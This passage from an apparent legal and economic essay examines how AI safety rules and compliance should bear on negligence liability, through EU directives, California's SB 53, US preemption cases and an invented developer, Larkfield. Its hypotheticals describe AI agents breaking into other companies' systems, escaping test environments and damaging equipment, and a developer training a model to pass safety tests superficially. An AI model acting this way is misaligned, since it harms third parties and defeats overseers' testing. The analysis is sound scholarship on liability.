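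Section 29 still leaves open how broadly to describe the risk. The warehouse owner would describe it as agents breaking into systems that block their work, while Larkfield might describe it as agents damaging refrigeration equipment, which is much harder to foresee. But the jury can choose a sensible description using the evidence about what developers knew, without having to extract one from a statute.

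### Germany and the European Union

Under section 823(2) of the German civil code, a person who breaks a law intended to protect someone else must pay for the resulting damage if the person was at fault. Courts first ask whether the legislature meant the law to protect individuals rather than just the public in general, and then whether it meant to protect the claimant's interest against the kind of danger involved. The section is especially useful to people who have lost money without suffering injury or property damage, because the code's main negligence provision usually doesn't cover them.

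Lawsuits over diesel cars show how much can depend on which harms a rule covers. Manufacturers had installed software that reduced emissions controls outside test conditions, which broke the EU's rules on vehicle approval. In 2020 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that those rules did not protect a buyer's interest in avoiding an unwanted purchase. In March 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union read the same rules as protecting individual buyers. Three months later the German court changed its position and allowed buyers to recover between 5 and 15 percent of the purchase price, even if the manufacturer had only been negligent.

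The EU's AI Act will probably raise similar arguments. Its first article lists a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights among the act's aims, so a victim can cite that very general purpose. But many of the act's duties are to keep records or inform regulators, and a German court might well decide that those duties protect individuals only indirectly.

The European Commission tried to write a scope test specifically for AI in its proposed AI Liability Directive. The directive defined a duty of care as a standard of conduct set by law to avoid damage to interests such as life, physical integrity and property. Article 4 would have allowed a court to presume that a defendant's carelessness caused what an AI system did, so the victim would not have to trace the cause through the software. The presumption would have applied only if the defendant had broken a duty "directly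 intended to protect against the damage that occurred." In the proposal's example, a person with a physical injury could not have obtained the presumption by showing that a provider had failed to file documents with the authorities. The EU abandoned the directive in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

A broader reform, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), survived. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless, and it expressly includes software. Under Article 10(2)(b), courts must presume a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered by the injured person." The manufacturer can then try to prove that the product was not defective.

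Replacing "accident" with "damage" does not settle the question in *Gorris*. The owners of the sheep would say the damage was dead sheep and the pens were meant to keep sheep alive, while Scott would say the pens were meant only to prevent deaths from disease. National courts will have to choose between these readings, with guidance from the EU's Court of Justice.

Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. Governments cannot adjust the scope test much, because the directive forbids them from giving victims more or less protection on the points it covers. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The courts must apply existing national law, interpreting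 it in line with the directive as far as they can.

### Four harms and two rules

SB 53, the California law on the most advanced models, builds most of its duties around "catastrophic risk." In the copy of the act published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the term means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to one of two results in a single incident. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The model must also do at least one of three things:

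- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find in substantially similar form elsewhere, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to the harm.

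The table uses four cases to compare this definition with Larkfield's rule, which requires biological-weapons tests. In the first, a terrorist follows a model's expert instructions and releases a pathogen that kills 300 people. In the second, a chatbot encourages a depressed user to commit suicide. In the third, an agent escapes from its developer's test environment and breaks into another company's servers, causing $5 million in damage. This case is invented but resembles the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. In the fourth, a swindler uses a model to imitate a grandson's voice and takes $40,000 from a retiree.

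| Harm | SB 53's catastrophic risk | Rule requiring biological-weapons tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that kills 300 people | Inside, unless the information was readily available elsewhere | Inside |
| Suicide of one user | Outside | Outside |
| Break-in during testing | Right type of conduct, but far too little damage; probably outside | Outside |
| Voice fraud | Outside | Outside |

The suicide meets no part of SB 53's definition. It involves one death, and although encouraging suicide is a crime in California, it is not one of the crimes the definition lists. A different rule could easily cover it. California's companion chatbot law requires operators to have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing suicidal content, and the protocol is meant to prevent suicides.

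The voice fraud seems closer to what SB 53 covers, because the law mentions theft by false pretense. But the definition covers thefts that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and here a human chose the victim and ran the scheme. If an agent had decided by itself to defraud the retiree, the conduct would fit the definition, but the $40,000 loss would not, because the definition requires a loss of more than $1 billion.

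The break-in is the most difficult case. SB 53 covers the development of a model as well as its release, so it does not matter that the agent was still in testing. The agent carried out a cyberattack without supervision and escaped its developer's control. The case falls short of the definition only because the loss was too small. It is not obvious how much that should matter, because the definition describes a *risk* of catastrophe, and a risk can be very large even when the actual harm is small.

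The pathogen that a man grew with help from Larkfield's model hospitalized forty people, too few to meet the threshold of more than 50. But an attack with a biological weapon could have infected thousands, and it would be odd if the victims lost their claim because the attacker was clumsy. If a law required sprinklers only in theaters with more than 50 seats, a spectator burned on a night when ten people attended could still rely on it, because the number of seats determines which theaters need sprinklers and doesn't set a minimum number of victims.

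That argument is weaker for a loss that was never likely to become a catastrophe. An agent that opens a warehouse's loading schedule without authorization has committed an intrusion, but a $5 million loss may be close to the worst that anyone could have expected from it. The owner would reply that an agent willing to break into a warehouse's computers might also break into a power station's. If tests would have shown the agent repeatedly attacking whatever blocked its work, including critical infrastructure, then the small loss was a lucky result of a catastrophic risk. If they would have shown it only guessing a weak password on one machine, the risk was probably not catastrophic.

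Both sides could find support elsewhere in the act. In its findings, the legislature mentions hacking, biological attacks and loss of control without setting a minimum size, and calls for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks." A company would answer that the legislature chose its thresholds deliberately. The California State Assembly analysis of the bill repeats the figure of 50 people, so legislators can hardly have overlooked it. The company could add that the findings describe the act's aim as "more transparency," which would make its purpose to inform the public, not to prevent injuries. But the legislature also found that reporting is needed for "protection of the public," which weakens that argument.

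The act's structure suggests that its duties differ in scope. Developers must report "critical safety incidents," which include a loss of control that kills or injures even one person. If a company failed to report such an incident and the same problem later injured someone else, the second victim could argue that the reporting duty covered injury to a single person. The duty to follow a safety framework is harder to extend to smaller harms, since the act defines a framework as a set of procedures for managing catastrophic risks. On that reading, Larkfield's broken promise to test its agent on 200 office tasks would probably not give the warehouse owner a claim of negligence per se, even if a company's own promise should count as a rule.

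The European directive would cover a different set of harms. It would allow claims over the suicide or the deadly attack if the model was defective. The company whose servers were damaged could not claim, because only individuals can. The retiree could not claim either, because the directive does not cover money lost without injury or damage to property or data.

### What a narrow scope does to incentives

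A narrow scope can leave people unprotected even when the rule was written for them. Porat shows this with a law that requires stair railings in workplaces with at least five disabled employees. Suppose that railings cost 80 and prevent expected harm of 60 to disabled employees and 30 to everyone else. Neither benefit alone would justify the railings, but together they do:

60 + 30 = 90 > 80.

If only disabled employees can recover damages, an employer that cares only about money will pay them an expected 60 instead of spending 80 on railings. The disabled employees then have no railings either, and most people would prefer not falling to being compensated for a fall.

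The same can happen with AI. A rule meant to prevent catastrophes might require developers to isolate the computers on which they test agents. If isolation costs a company $8 million a year and prevents $6 million in expected losses from catastrophes and $3 million from smaller break-ins, it is worth having. But if only victims of catastrophes can use the breach to prove fault, a company that skips isolation can expect to pay $6 million in damages. A $1 million fine, the maximum under SB 53 for one violation, would raise that to $7 million, still less than the cost of complying.

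A narrow scope would do no damage if isolation prevented $10 million in catastrophic losses, because those losses alone would exceed the cost of isolation. Porat acknowledges this but points out that courts seldom know the real numbers. A scope with no limits could make companies spend too much on precautions. If a precaution costs 80 and removes only 30 of a total risk of 90, a company that has to pay for all 90 whenever it omits the precaution will spend 80 to prevent 30. This is a reason to exclude harm that the precaution could not have affected, such as the spoiled food in the case of the skipped biology test.

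Victims outside a rule's scope can still sue for ordinary negligence. Porat cites *Anderson v. Turton Development*, a 1997 Georgia case in which someone fell on a badly designed wheelchair ramp. The victim was neither disabled nor elderly, so could not rely on the state's accessibility law, but succeeded on the ordinary negligence claim. The warehouse owner could also sue for ordinary negligence, though the skipped biology test would probably be of little use as evidence. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts ask whether a standard applies to the risk at issue and often worry about evidence that could mislead a jury.

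The more often ordinary negligence claims succeed, the more they repair the incentives. Without the fine, complying would be cheaper for the developer in the isolation example only if victims of smaller break-ins recovered more than two-thirds of their losses, since $6 million plus two-thirds of $3 million equals the $8 million cost of complying. Many victims will recover less, because proving what a reasonable AI developer would have done requires experts and money.

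Under breach-only fault, if SB 53 were the only safety rule that applied, the family of a user who died by suicide would have no negligence claim against the developer, even if the developer had known for months that its chatbot encouraged people to kill themselves.

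## Deciding what obeying the rule is worth in court

Larkfield passed both required tests before its agent broke into the warehouse's controls. When the warehouse's owner sues, the company will want the jury to hear about those tests, though its lawyers would prefer that the tests end the case before it reaches a jury. The effect of obeying a safety rule has ranged under American law from none to full immunity, depending on the state, the kind of claim and whether the rule is federal.

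### When the jury may not hear about it

Michael Sullivan fell through the frame of a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed. Two spring-loaded pins held the platform in place, and he argued that the design was defective because a user could accidentally rotate them off the platform. The trial judge barred the manufacturer's expert from testifying that most manufacturers used this kind of pin and that the scaffold met the standards of a private standards body and of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA at all. When they asked to examine a scaffold, the defense lawyers had to cover its certification stickers first. The jury awarded $2.5 million.

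Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the verdict. Mundy (2023), in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, reasoned that strict product liability concerns the product, not the manufacturer's conduct, and that a certificate shows only that an organization would approve the design. A manufacturer can presumably still tell jurors how a pin works and what it takes to dislodge it, but not that the design meets OSHA standards. Only three of the six justices signed that opinion, while a fourth agreed with the result and wrote separately, and two dissented. *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*, a note on the case by the law firm Faegre Drinker, lists just one other state that keeps evidence of compliance with safety standards out of trials over product design.

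The ruling does not help the warehouse owner, who is suing for negligence. Sullivan had dropped his negligence claim, and Mundy excluded the evidence because compliance shows due care. Due care is the issue in a negligence case, so even a Pennsylvania jury would hear about Larkfield's tests.

### Evidence that the jury can weigh

Nearly everywhere else, compliance is evidence for the jury to weigh. The usual authority in negligence cases is section 288C of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, from 1965. Section 4(b) of the *Restatement (Third)* on products, which Mundy quotes, applies the same approach to designs and warnings. The jury may consider compliance, but compliance "does not preclude as a matter of law a finding of product defect."

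Under Section 4(b), compliance also counts only toward the risks that the rule was meant to reduce. Larkfield's biology test is some evidence that the company was careful about biological weapons, but almost none that it was careful about agents that break into other people's computers.

This mirrors the limit that defeated the sheep owners in *Gorris*. Breach-only fault applies that limit to victims but not to companies. The warehouse owner could not have used a skipped biology test against Larkfield, yet Larkfield wins because it passed one. It is hard to justify treating the two sides so differently, except on the ground that it keeps trials short.

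Courts' reluctance to let compliance settle a case owes much to an older decision about industry custom. In March 1928 two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. Radio stations had broadcast a storm warning, but neither tug had a working receiver. The owners pointed out that most tug companies did not supply receivers. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs unseaworthy. He wrote, in a passage Hurwitz and Lu quote, that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that "courts must in the end say what is required." He did not need to go that far, because some tugs did carry radios and there was no settled custom to overrule.

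If custom set the legal duty, tug companies could have made it legally reasonable to sail without radios by all declining to buy them. That danger is smaller with a regulation, because the officials who write it don't save money when it is lax. *The T.J. Hooper* is therefore a better argument against deferring to private standards than against deferring to regulators. Many of today's AI safety rules are private standards, including the frameworks that developers write for themselves.

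Hurwitz and Lu add a reason for caution about AI standards in particular. Railroads and carmakers had decades of accidents to learn from before their standards became law. Standards bodies are writing rules for AI before anyone has much experience of how it fails, so a court has less reason to assume that a standard reflects lessons from past failures.

### A presumption in the company's favor

Some legislatures have made compliance create a presumption rather than just count as evidence. Kansas treats a product that met government safety standards when it was made as free of defects, unless the injured person proves that a reasonably prudent seller could and would have taken additional precautions. The injured person would have had to prove something close to that without the statute, so it changes less than it seems to.

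Texas gives manufacturers more protection but limits it more carefully. Section 82.008 of its Civil Practice and Remedies Code presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a product's design or labeling if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard governing the risk that caused the harm. A similar presumption covers products that a federal agency approved after fully considering their risks and benefits. The injured person can overcome either presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information that mattered to the government's decision. Neither presumption covers manufacturing flaws.

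Even if Larkfield's rule were federal and its model counted as a product, this statute would still not help Larkfield in the warehouse case, because neither test governed the risk of break-ins. A developer would have a much better claim to the presumption if it had passed the biology test and its model then helped someone make a pathogen.

The exception for withheld information may be weaker than it looks. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that people cannot sue under state law for fraud on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because policing such fraud is the agency's job. In 2012, a federal appeals court relied on that decision to limit a similar exception in Texas's drug-warning statute. Under its ruling, an injured patient can use the exception only if the FDA itself has found fraud. Legislators who want an exception for dishonest companies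 need to decide who will determine whether a company was dishonest.

### When federal law displaces the claim

Compliance carries the most weight when federal law preempts a state claim. The Supreme Court treats a state jury's award of damages as a kind of state requirement. If a federal rule displaces that requirement, the claim fails, even if a jury would have found the company careless.

Alexis Geier was hurt in a 1987 Honda Accord that had no driver's airbag, and she argued that Honda was negligent to leave it out. Federal rules required passive restraints, such as airbags or automatic seat belts, in some but not all cars of that year, according to FindLaw's summary. The governing statute had a clause preserving tort claims, and headnotes to the U.S. Supreme Court decision describe it as allowing suits where a federal standard is only a minimum. This standard was more than a minimum because,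 according to the U.S. Supreme Court (2000), the Department of Transportation had deliberately rejected an all-airbag rule in favor of a mix of devices, phased in gradually. The department wanted to gather data on which devices worked best and to avoid another public backlash like the one against 1970s cars that would not start until people buckled up. The justices held, five to four, that a duty to put airbags in every car would have obstructed that plan, although Honda had been free to install one.

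The Court later showed how unusual those facts were. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), carmakers could choose between two kinds of belt for certain rear seats, and Mazda had chosen the lap-only belt. The justices let the suit go ahead because the department had allowed the choice mostly out of concern about cost, not to preserve variety.

The law on medical devices is simpler because Congress wrote a clause about them. In the 1970s the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, caused serious infections and several deaths, and states such as California began to require approval before sale. Congress responded in 1976 with federal oversight and a ban on state requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008, reproduced by FindLaw) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it to ten atmospheres, though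 the label set a limit of eight. The Supreme Court held, eight to one, that federal approval barred his claims that the catheter was badly designed and labeled.

The quality of the review mattered to the outcome. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for full premarket approval, and the manufacturer needed permission for later changes that affected safety. Most devices take an easier route, known as 510(k), by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In 2005 the agency cleared 3,148 devices that way and fully approved 32. In an earlier case, *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Court had refused to give 510(k) clearance the same effect because the process was "focused on equivalence, not safety."

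After *Riegel*, a patient can still sue the manufacturer of an approved device through a "parallel" claim, which alleges under state law that the company broke a duty matching the federal requirements. American law is already very close to breach-only fault for these devices, although their manufacturers face much heavier review than any AI developer now does.

A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result for drugs in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine and received an injection of Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug. The drug got into an artery, gangrene set in, and doctors amputated her forearm. The FDA-approved label warned about injecting an artery, but it did not specifically warn against pushing the drug straight into a vein by syringe, which is riskier than using a drip. A Vermont jury awarded her $7.4 million,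 and six justices upheld the judgment.

The *Wyeth* majority had two main grounds for allowing the suit. First, when Congress wrote a preemption clause for medical devices, it declined to write one for prescription drugs, and in 1962 it had said that only a direct conflict would displace state law. Second, FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning first and ask for approval afterward, so Wyeth could have obeyed both the agency and the jury. The difference between *Riegel* and *Wyeth* has little to do with how carefully the FDA examines each product, since new drugs also go through a demanding review.

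The second ground did not extend to makers of generic drugs, who must copy the brand-name label and cannot strengthen it themselves. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court therefore held that federal law barred failure-to-warn claims against them. Someone who loses an arm to generic Phenergan usually cannot sue, though they could have if they had taken the brand-name version.

The newest ruling extends *Riegel* to weedkiller. John Durnell used Roundup for about twenty years, developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma and won more than $1 million from a Missouri jury because the label carried no cancer warning. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that judgment by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label and repeatedly found that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer. Monsanto could not add the warning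 without the agency's approval, and the pesticide statute has a clause much like the one for medical devices. The law firm Dechert reads the opinion as also applying to over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and certain foods, whose statutes contain similar clauses.

| Product | Clause displacing state requirements | Could the company have added the precaution itself? | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 Accord without an airbag | Yes, but with a clause preserving tort claims | Yes | Barred |
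| Catheter with premarket approval | Yes | No | Barred |
| Brand-name Phenergan | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Generic drug | No | No | Barred |
| Roundup | Yes | No | Barred |

Apart from the Accord case, the claim failed whenever the company could not lawfully have done what the jury wanted. Deference is easy to justify there, and the Third Restatement reaches the same result without preemption, since nobody is negligent for omitting a precaution that a statute forbids. Larkfield is different because no rule stopped the company from running a third test.

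### Reasons to make compliance a defense

The argument for protecting companies that could have done more than the rules required is mainly that regulators judge risk better than juries. The majority in *Riegel* observed that a jury sees the person a product hurt but not the people it helped. The FDA once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those using it survived, because the alternatives were so poor. Jurors who hear from the parents of a child who died may find that decision hard to accept.

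*Deterring Inefficient Pharmaceutical Litigation* (Viscusi et al., 1994) argues on economic grounds that if the FDA already demands about the right amount of safety, the added threat of lawsuits will push companies past it, and some useful drugs will never reach patients. *The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense* (Ausness, 1996) argues that compliance with federal product standards should give manufacturers much stronger protection than it does under the Restatement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the Pennsylvania court in *Sullivan* that a compliance defense would also encourage manufacturers to comply.

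The economic argument for a compliance defense depends on juries making mistakes, or on companies expecting them to. If a rule requires the right amount of care, any extra precaution costs more than the harm it would prevent (*B* is greater than *PL*), so a jury that applied the negligence standard correctly would find for the company even without the defense. Both problems are real, but they have to be weighed against the mistakes that regulators make.

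Kavanaugh, who wrote the majority opinion in *Durnell*, also objected to punishing a company afterward for doing what the government had required, which he saw as unfair, and stressed the value of selling a product nationwide under one label. The fairness argument is strong for Monsanto, which had to use the approved label, but weaker where a rule sets a minimum that the company may exceed.

### Reasons to keep it as evidence

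Schwartz (1988) defended the traditional approach in *The Role of Federal Safety Regulations in Products Liability Actions*, partly because many federal standards are minimums and because the agencies that write them are often short of money and staff. In *Wyeth*, the U.S. Supreme Court likewise noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor about 11,000 drugs.

The history of Phenergan's label is one example. Wyeth applied to change the label in 1981, and the FDA approved the application in 1998. In between, the agency suggested a different warning about arteries, Wyeth submitted a revised label that included it, and the agency did not reply. Eight years later it told the company to keep the old wording. The trial record contained at least twenty reports of similar amputations since the 1960s. The government's brief for the FDA described approval as the agency's expert weighing of risks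 and benefits, but the trial judge found that the agency had given this danger no more than passing attention. In *Brief of Amici Curiae Former FDA Commissioners* (Sabbeth and Vladeck, 2008), two former heads of the agency sided with the patient.

Regulators also depend on companies for much of what they know. Rabin (2000), in *Reassessing Regulatory Compliance*, noted that lawsuits can reveal information about risks that an agency lacks, and Breyer (2009), in *Wyeth v. Levine*, wrote that state tort law will sometimes help the FDA "uncover unknown drug hazards." In her *Durnell* dissent, Jackson made the same point about pesticides. She described a Roundup product whose label the EPA approved in 1999. The agency soon learned that the product could leak onto the user, and fined Monsanto for selling it under that label.

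The *Durnell* majority replied that the EPA has its own ways of learning about harm. Manufacturers must report new evidence of harm or face penalties, the agency can demand more data, and it must review each pesticide every fifteen years. Anyone can petition for a change and go to court if the agency refuses. This fairly answers the objection that a label can never change once it is approved. But a petitioner, unlike a plaintiff, cannot force a company to hand over its files, and the agency has to suspect a problem before it will ask for more data.

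Companies can also influence the rules that would protect them. Thomas joined the *Durnell* majority but wrote separately that large established firms often have considerable influence over agency rules. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, reports that some commenters doubted whether AI companies should get safe harbors at all. For AI, the worry extends to private auditors. The report quotes a nonprofit, The Future Society, which warned of "liability-washing," where a company commissions an outside audit to escape liability.

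These objections show that an agency's approval is not always the considered judgment that supporters of the defense have in mind. They don't prove that juries do better than regulators.

### When deference makes sense

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because the defenders tend to picture a regulator at its best and the critics one at its worst. A comment to section 4 of the products Restatement is an attempt to distinguish the two situations. It allows a court to treat compliance as conclusive in unusual cases, where the standard is recent, addresses the very issue in dispute and came out of a thorough and expert process. Compliance deserves little or no weight if the company gave the agency false information or withheld what it needed. The Texas statute takes a similar approach. Sharkey (2008), in *Products Liability Preemption*, would have courts check the agency's record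 to see whether the agency considered the risk in the lawsuit, instead of guessing what Congress wanted.

Put together, these sources suggest that obedience deserves great weight when four conditions hold:

1. The agency considered the particular risk that caused the harm.
2. It had the important information, including what the company knew.
3. It meant the rule to be the right amount of safety, not just a minimum.
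4. It keeps the rule up to date.

The conditions explain more of the cases than one might expect. The airbag rule met the third condition because the department had rejected a stricter version. Phenergan's label failed the first. The EPA had made a specific finding on glyphosate and cancer, and *Durnell* distinguished *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences*, an earlier case brought by farmers who said a pesticide had damaged their crops. The farmers' claims over the label's promises of effectiveness had survived because the EPA did not review such promises.

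These conditions do not describe current law, however. Preemption depends on what Congress enacted, and a clear enough clause can protect a company even if the agency did its job badly. People who accept the conditions also disagree about what should happen when a company meets them. Some would end the lawsuit, and others would just tell the jury to take compliance seriously. There is also a practical dispute over who decides. In 2019 the Supreme Court gave judges the job of interpreting the agency's actions in drug cases, and a jury would probably be less patient than a judge with a long regulatory file.

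### How present AI rules measure up

No federal statute yet sets safety rules for the most advanced models, so for now courts have to decide how much weight to give compliance with state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Both preserve claims under other law, so compliance can serve as evidence but does not bar a claim. The conditions suggest that the legislatures were right to limit compliance to that role.

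On the first condition, California's legislature considered only broad kinds of danger, and no official has to examine a model before its release. California has nothing comparable to the EPA's finding on glyphosate. Larkfield's invented rule does better because it requires a test for a named danger, but it involves no judgment about agents in office networks.

Besides reporting incidents, developers must send summaries of certain risk assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services. But they don't have to hand over full test results or give officials access to the model, and they may black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets and security. A pesticide company has to give the EPA far more information before it can sell a pesticide.

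The third condition is most clearly unmet, because a law that leaves each company to write its own framework cannot reflect a public decision about how much safety is right.

SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks every year, and from 2027 a state department must recommend changes to the law's main definitions annually. That is much faster than the fifteen-year cycle for pesticides, which would be too slow for AI, since ChatGPT is only four years old. But the legislature has to pass any change to the definitions, and the companies review their own frameworks.

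The European Union comes closer on information. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of the most capable general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. Companies that follow the act's recognized standards are presumed to comply with it, but that presumption does not settle a claim for damages. Under the new Product Liability Directive, a court considers safety requirements as one of several factors when deciding whether a product is defective. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that legal requirements *caused* the defect, which resembles Monsanto's position, but not by showing only that the product met every requirement.

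Medical software is the main kind of AI product that American officials already review individually before sale. Most AI-enabled medical devices have reached the market through the 510(k) route, and under *Lohr*, patients can generally still sue over the design of devices cleared that way.

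## Working out what a developer will do under each rule of fault

Developers respond to a rule of fault long before any accident. If Larkfield's lawyers know that passing two tests will end any lawsuit, the company will plan its safety work differently than if the test results are only evidence for a jury to weigh.

Economists usually predict what a company will do by assuming that it minimizes the total of its spending on precautions and the damages it expects to pay. Developers also care about their customers, their reputations and not hurting people. Ramakrishnan accepts that AI companies don't make every decision out of narrow self-interest, but thinks it would be just as unwise to assume that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products. The economists' assumption is most useful for showing the direction in which a rule changes a developer's incentives.

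### An example with two kinds of risk

Suppose Larkfield's next model poses some risks that the safety rule names, such as helping someone grow a pathogen, and others that the rule omits because nobody thought of them, such as breaking into a warehouse's controls. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and "harm" means expected harm.

- The named risks carry a harm of 10. The required test program costs 2 and removes 6, provided Larkfield runs it honestly and fixes what it finds.
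- The unnamed risks carry a harm of 12. Searching for them, perhaps by giving the agent hundreds of ordinary jobs and watching for surprises, costs 3 and removes 8.

The total cost to society is the cost of the precautions plus the harm that remains, whoever ends up paying for it.

| What Larkfield does | Cost of precautions | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| Tests only | 2 | 16 | 18 |
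| Search only | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Tests and search | 5 | 8 | 13 |

Both precautions are worth taking, since each costs less than the harm it prevents. The numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate real ones with much confidence, especially for risks that no one has identified yet.

### When only a breach counts

Under breach-only fault, Larkfield runs the tests, because they cost 2 and skipping them would leave it owing damages for the 6 in harm they would have prevented. The search costs 3 and saves nothing in damages, because no victim of an unnamed risk can win. Larkfield therefore runs only the tests, and the total is 18, 5 more than if it had done both.

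That is still better than the 22 that society would bear with no precautions. Breach-only fault would be an improvement if a legislature's only realistic alternative were no liability and no rule.

Larkfield might search anyway to protect its reputation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that market pressure supports liability best when a product hurts the people who buy it. A grocery chain that dislikes Larkfield's agent can switch to a competitor's, but the warehouse owner was never a customer and has no such option.

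Now suppose there is a cheaper way to pass the tests. For 0.5, Larkfield can train the model to refuse the particular questions on the test, which removes only 1 of the 10 in named harm. This saves the company 1.5, and the total rises to

0.5 + 9 + 12 = 21.5.

Society is barely better off than with no precautions. Larkfield might hesitate if a court could later treat the faked pass as a breach, because it would then owe the extra 5 in harm that honest testing would have prevented. Honest testing becomes cheaper when the chance of this exceeds 1.5/5, or 30 percent. Breach-only fault therefore depends heavily on tests that are hard to fake or courts that are good at catching fakes.

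### When testing crowds out searching

So far, Larkfield could have done both the tests and the search but chose to do only one. In practice, the same few researchers may have to do both, so the two tasks would compete for their time.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer whose workers have several duties, some much easier to measure than others. Attention given to one duty makes it harder to attend to the rest, so a reward for the measurable duty draws effort away from the others. One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, a factory worker paid by the piece may turn out more pieces of lower quality, or wear out the machines.

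Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder one duty is to measure, the weaker the rewards for competing duties should be. A flat wage can be best even when the employer can measure part of the work well. In slides on the same theory, Holmstrom (2018) lists BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico among scandals in which companies got what they paid for, which at BP was output at the expense of safety.

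Suppose Larkfield has one safety team, with time for only one job before release. Without a rule, the team searches for unnamed risks, because the company's customers hate surprises, and the total cost is 17. A new rule then makes the tests compulsory. The team drops the search to run the tests, and the total rises to 18. The rule has made society slightly worse off, even though the company obeyed it in good faith and the tests worked. If Larkfield could hire a second team, the total would fall to 13, so the harm from the rule depends on how scarce skilled safety researchers are.

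An employer can encourage a neglected duty by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing duties. Similarly, a court can hold developers responsible for failing to search for hazards, or give them less protection from liability for passing tests. The comparison is loose, because an employer can adjust wages every year, while a verdict may arrive long after the people who planned the testing have left. But it suggests that a legislature should be most reluctant to offer complete protection for passing tests when the important safety work is hard to test.

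### What a residual duty adds

If Larkfield still owes a residual duty of care, victims of unnamed risks can argue that a reasonable developer would have searched. Assume that they can recover only for the 8 in harm that a search would have prevented, since they must prove that the missing search caused their losses. Call the chance that Larkfield is held liable for that harm *q*. Without a search, it expects to pay 8*q*, so it will search if

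8*q* > 3, which means *q* > 3/8.

The threshold chance of liability is the cost of the precaution divided by the expected harm it removes, or *B*/*PL* in the notation of reasonable care. A developer will take a very cheap and effective precaution even if the chance of liability is small. The test that would have protected the warehouse cost $200,000 and removed $400,000 in expected harm, so the chance would have to exceed one half. If a precaution is barely worth its cost, the developer will take it only when liability is nearly certain. Negligence law should therefore be better at securing precautions that are clearly worth their cost than marginal ones.

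Evidence of compliance can push the chance of liability below the threshold. Suppose Larkfield would be held liable half the time if jurors heard nothing about the required tests. It would then expect to pay 4 without a search, which is more than 3, so it would search. If learning that Larkfield passed every required test cuts the chance to 0.3, the expected payment falls to 2.4. Larkfield then skips the search, even though its legal duty has not changed, and the total rises from 13 to 18, the same as under breach-only fault.

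A drop of the same size from 0.8 to 0.6 would change nothing, because both are above 3/8. Nobody has measured how much such evidence sways juries in AI cases. In principle it should not help Larkfield much here, because the tests concerned other risks, but jurors may still think better of a company that passed them.

Defendants evidently hope that passing safety tests will help show they took reasonable care. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him, sued OpenAI in 2025. Ramakrishnan quotes OpenAI's reply, in which the company describes thorough safety testing and says that the model, GPT-4o, "passed that testing." The complaint alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. A jury that believed this might give the passed tests little weight. Ramakrishnan also proposes letting jurors infer carelessness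 from a model's egregious behavior alone, which would improve plaintiffs' odds.

Courts have an advantage over regulators in judging a developer's search for unknown risks. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, points out that a regulator ordinarily checks compliance whether or not anything has gone wrong, while a court examines a company's care only after harm occurs. Courts therefore examine far fewer companies and can look at each in more detail. Having an official review every developer's search would cost much more than reviewing only the one that missed something.

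### How strict the rule should be

Shavell's earlier paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), explains why a rule and liability can work better together than either does alone. In its model, companies differ in how much harm they could cause. Each company knows its own danger, but the regulator knows only how danger varies across the industry, so it has to set one level of care for everyone. The best single level suits a company of average danger, so it makes safer companies spend too much on care and lets more dangerous ones spend too little.

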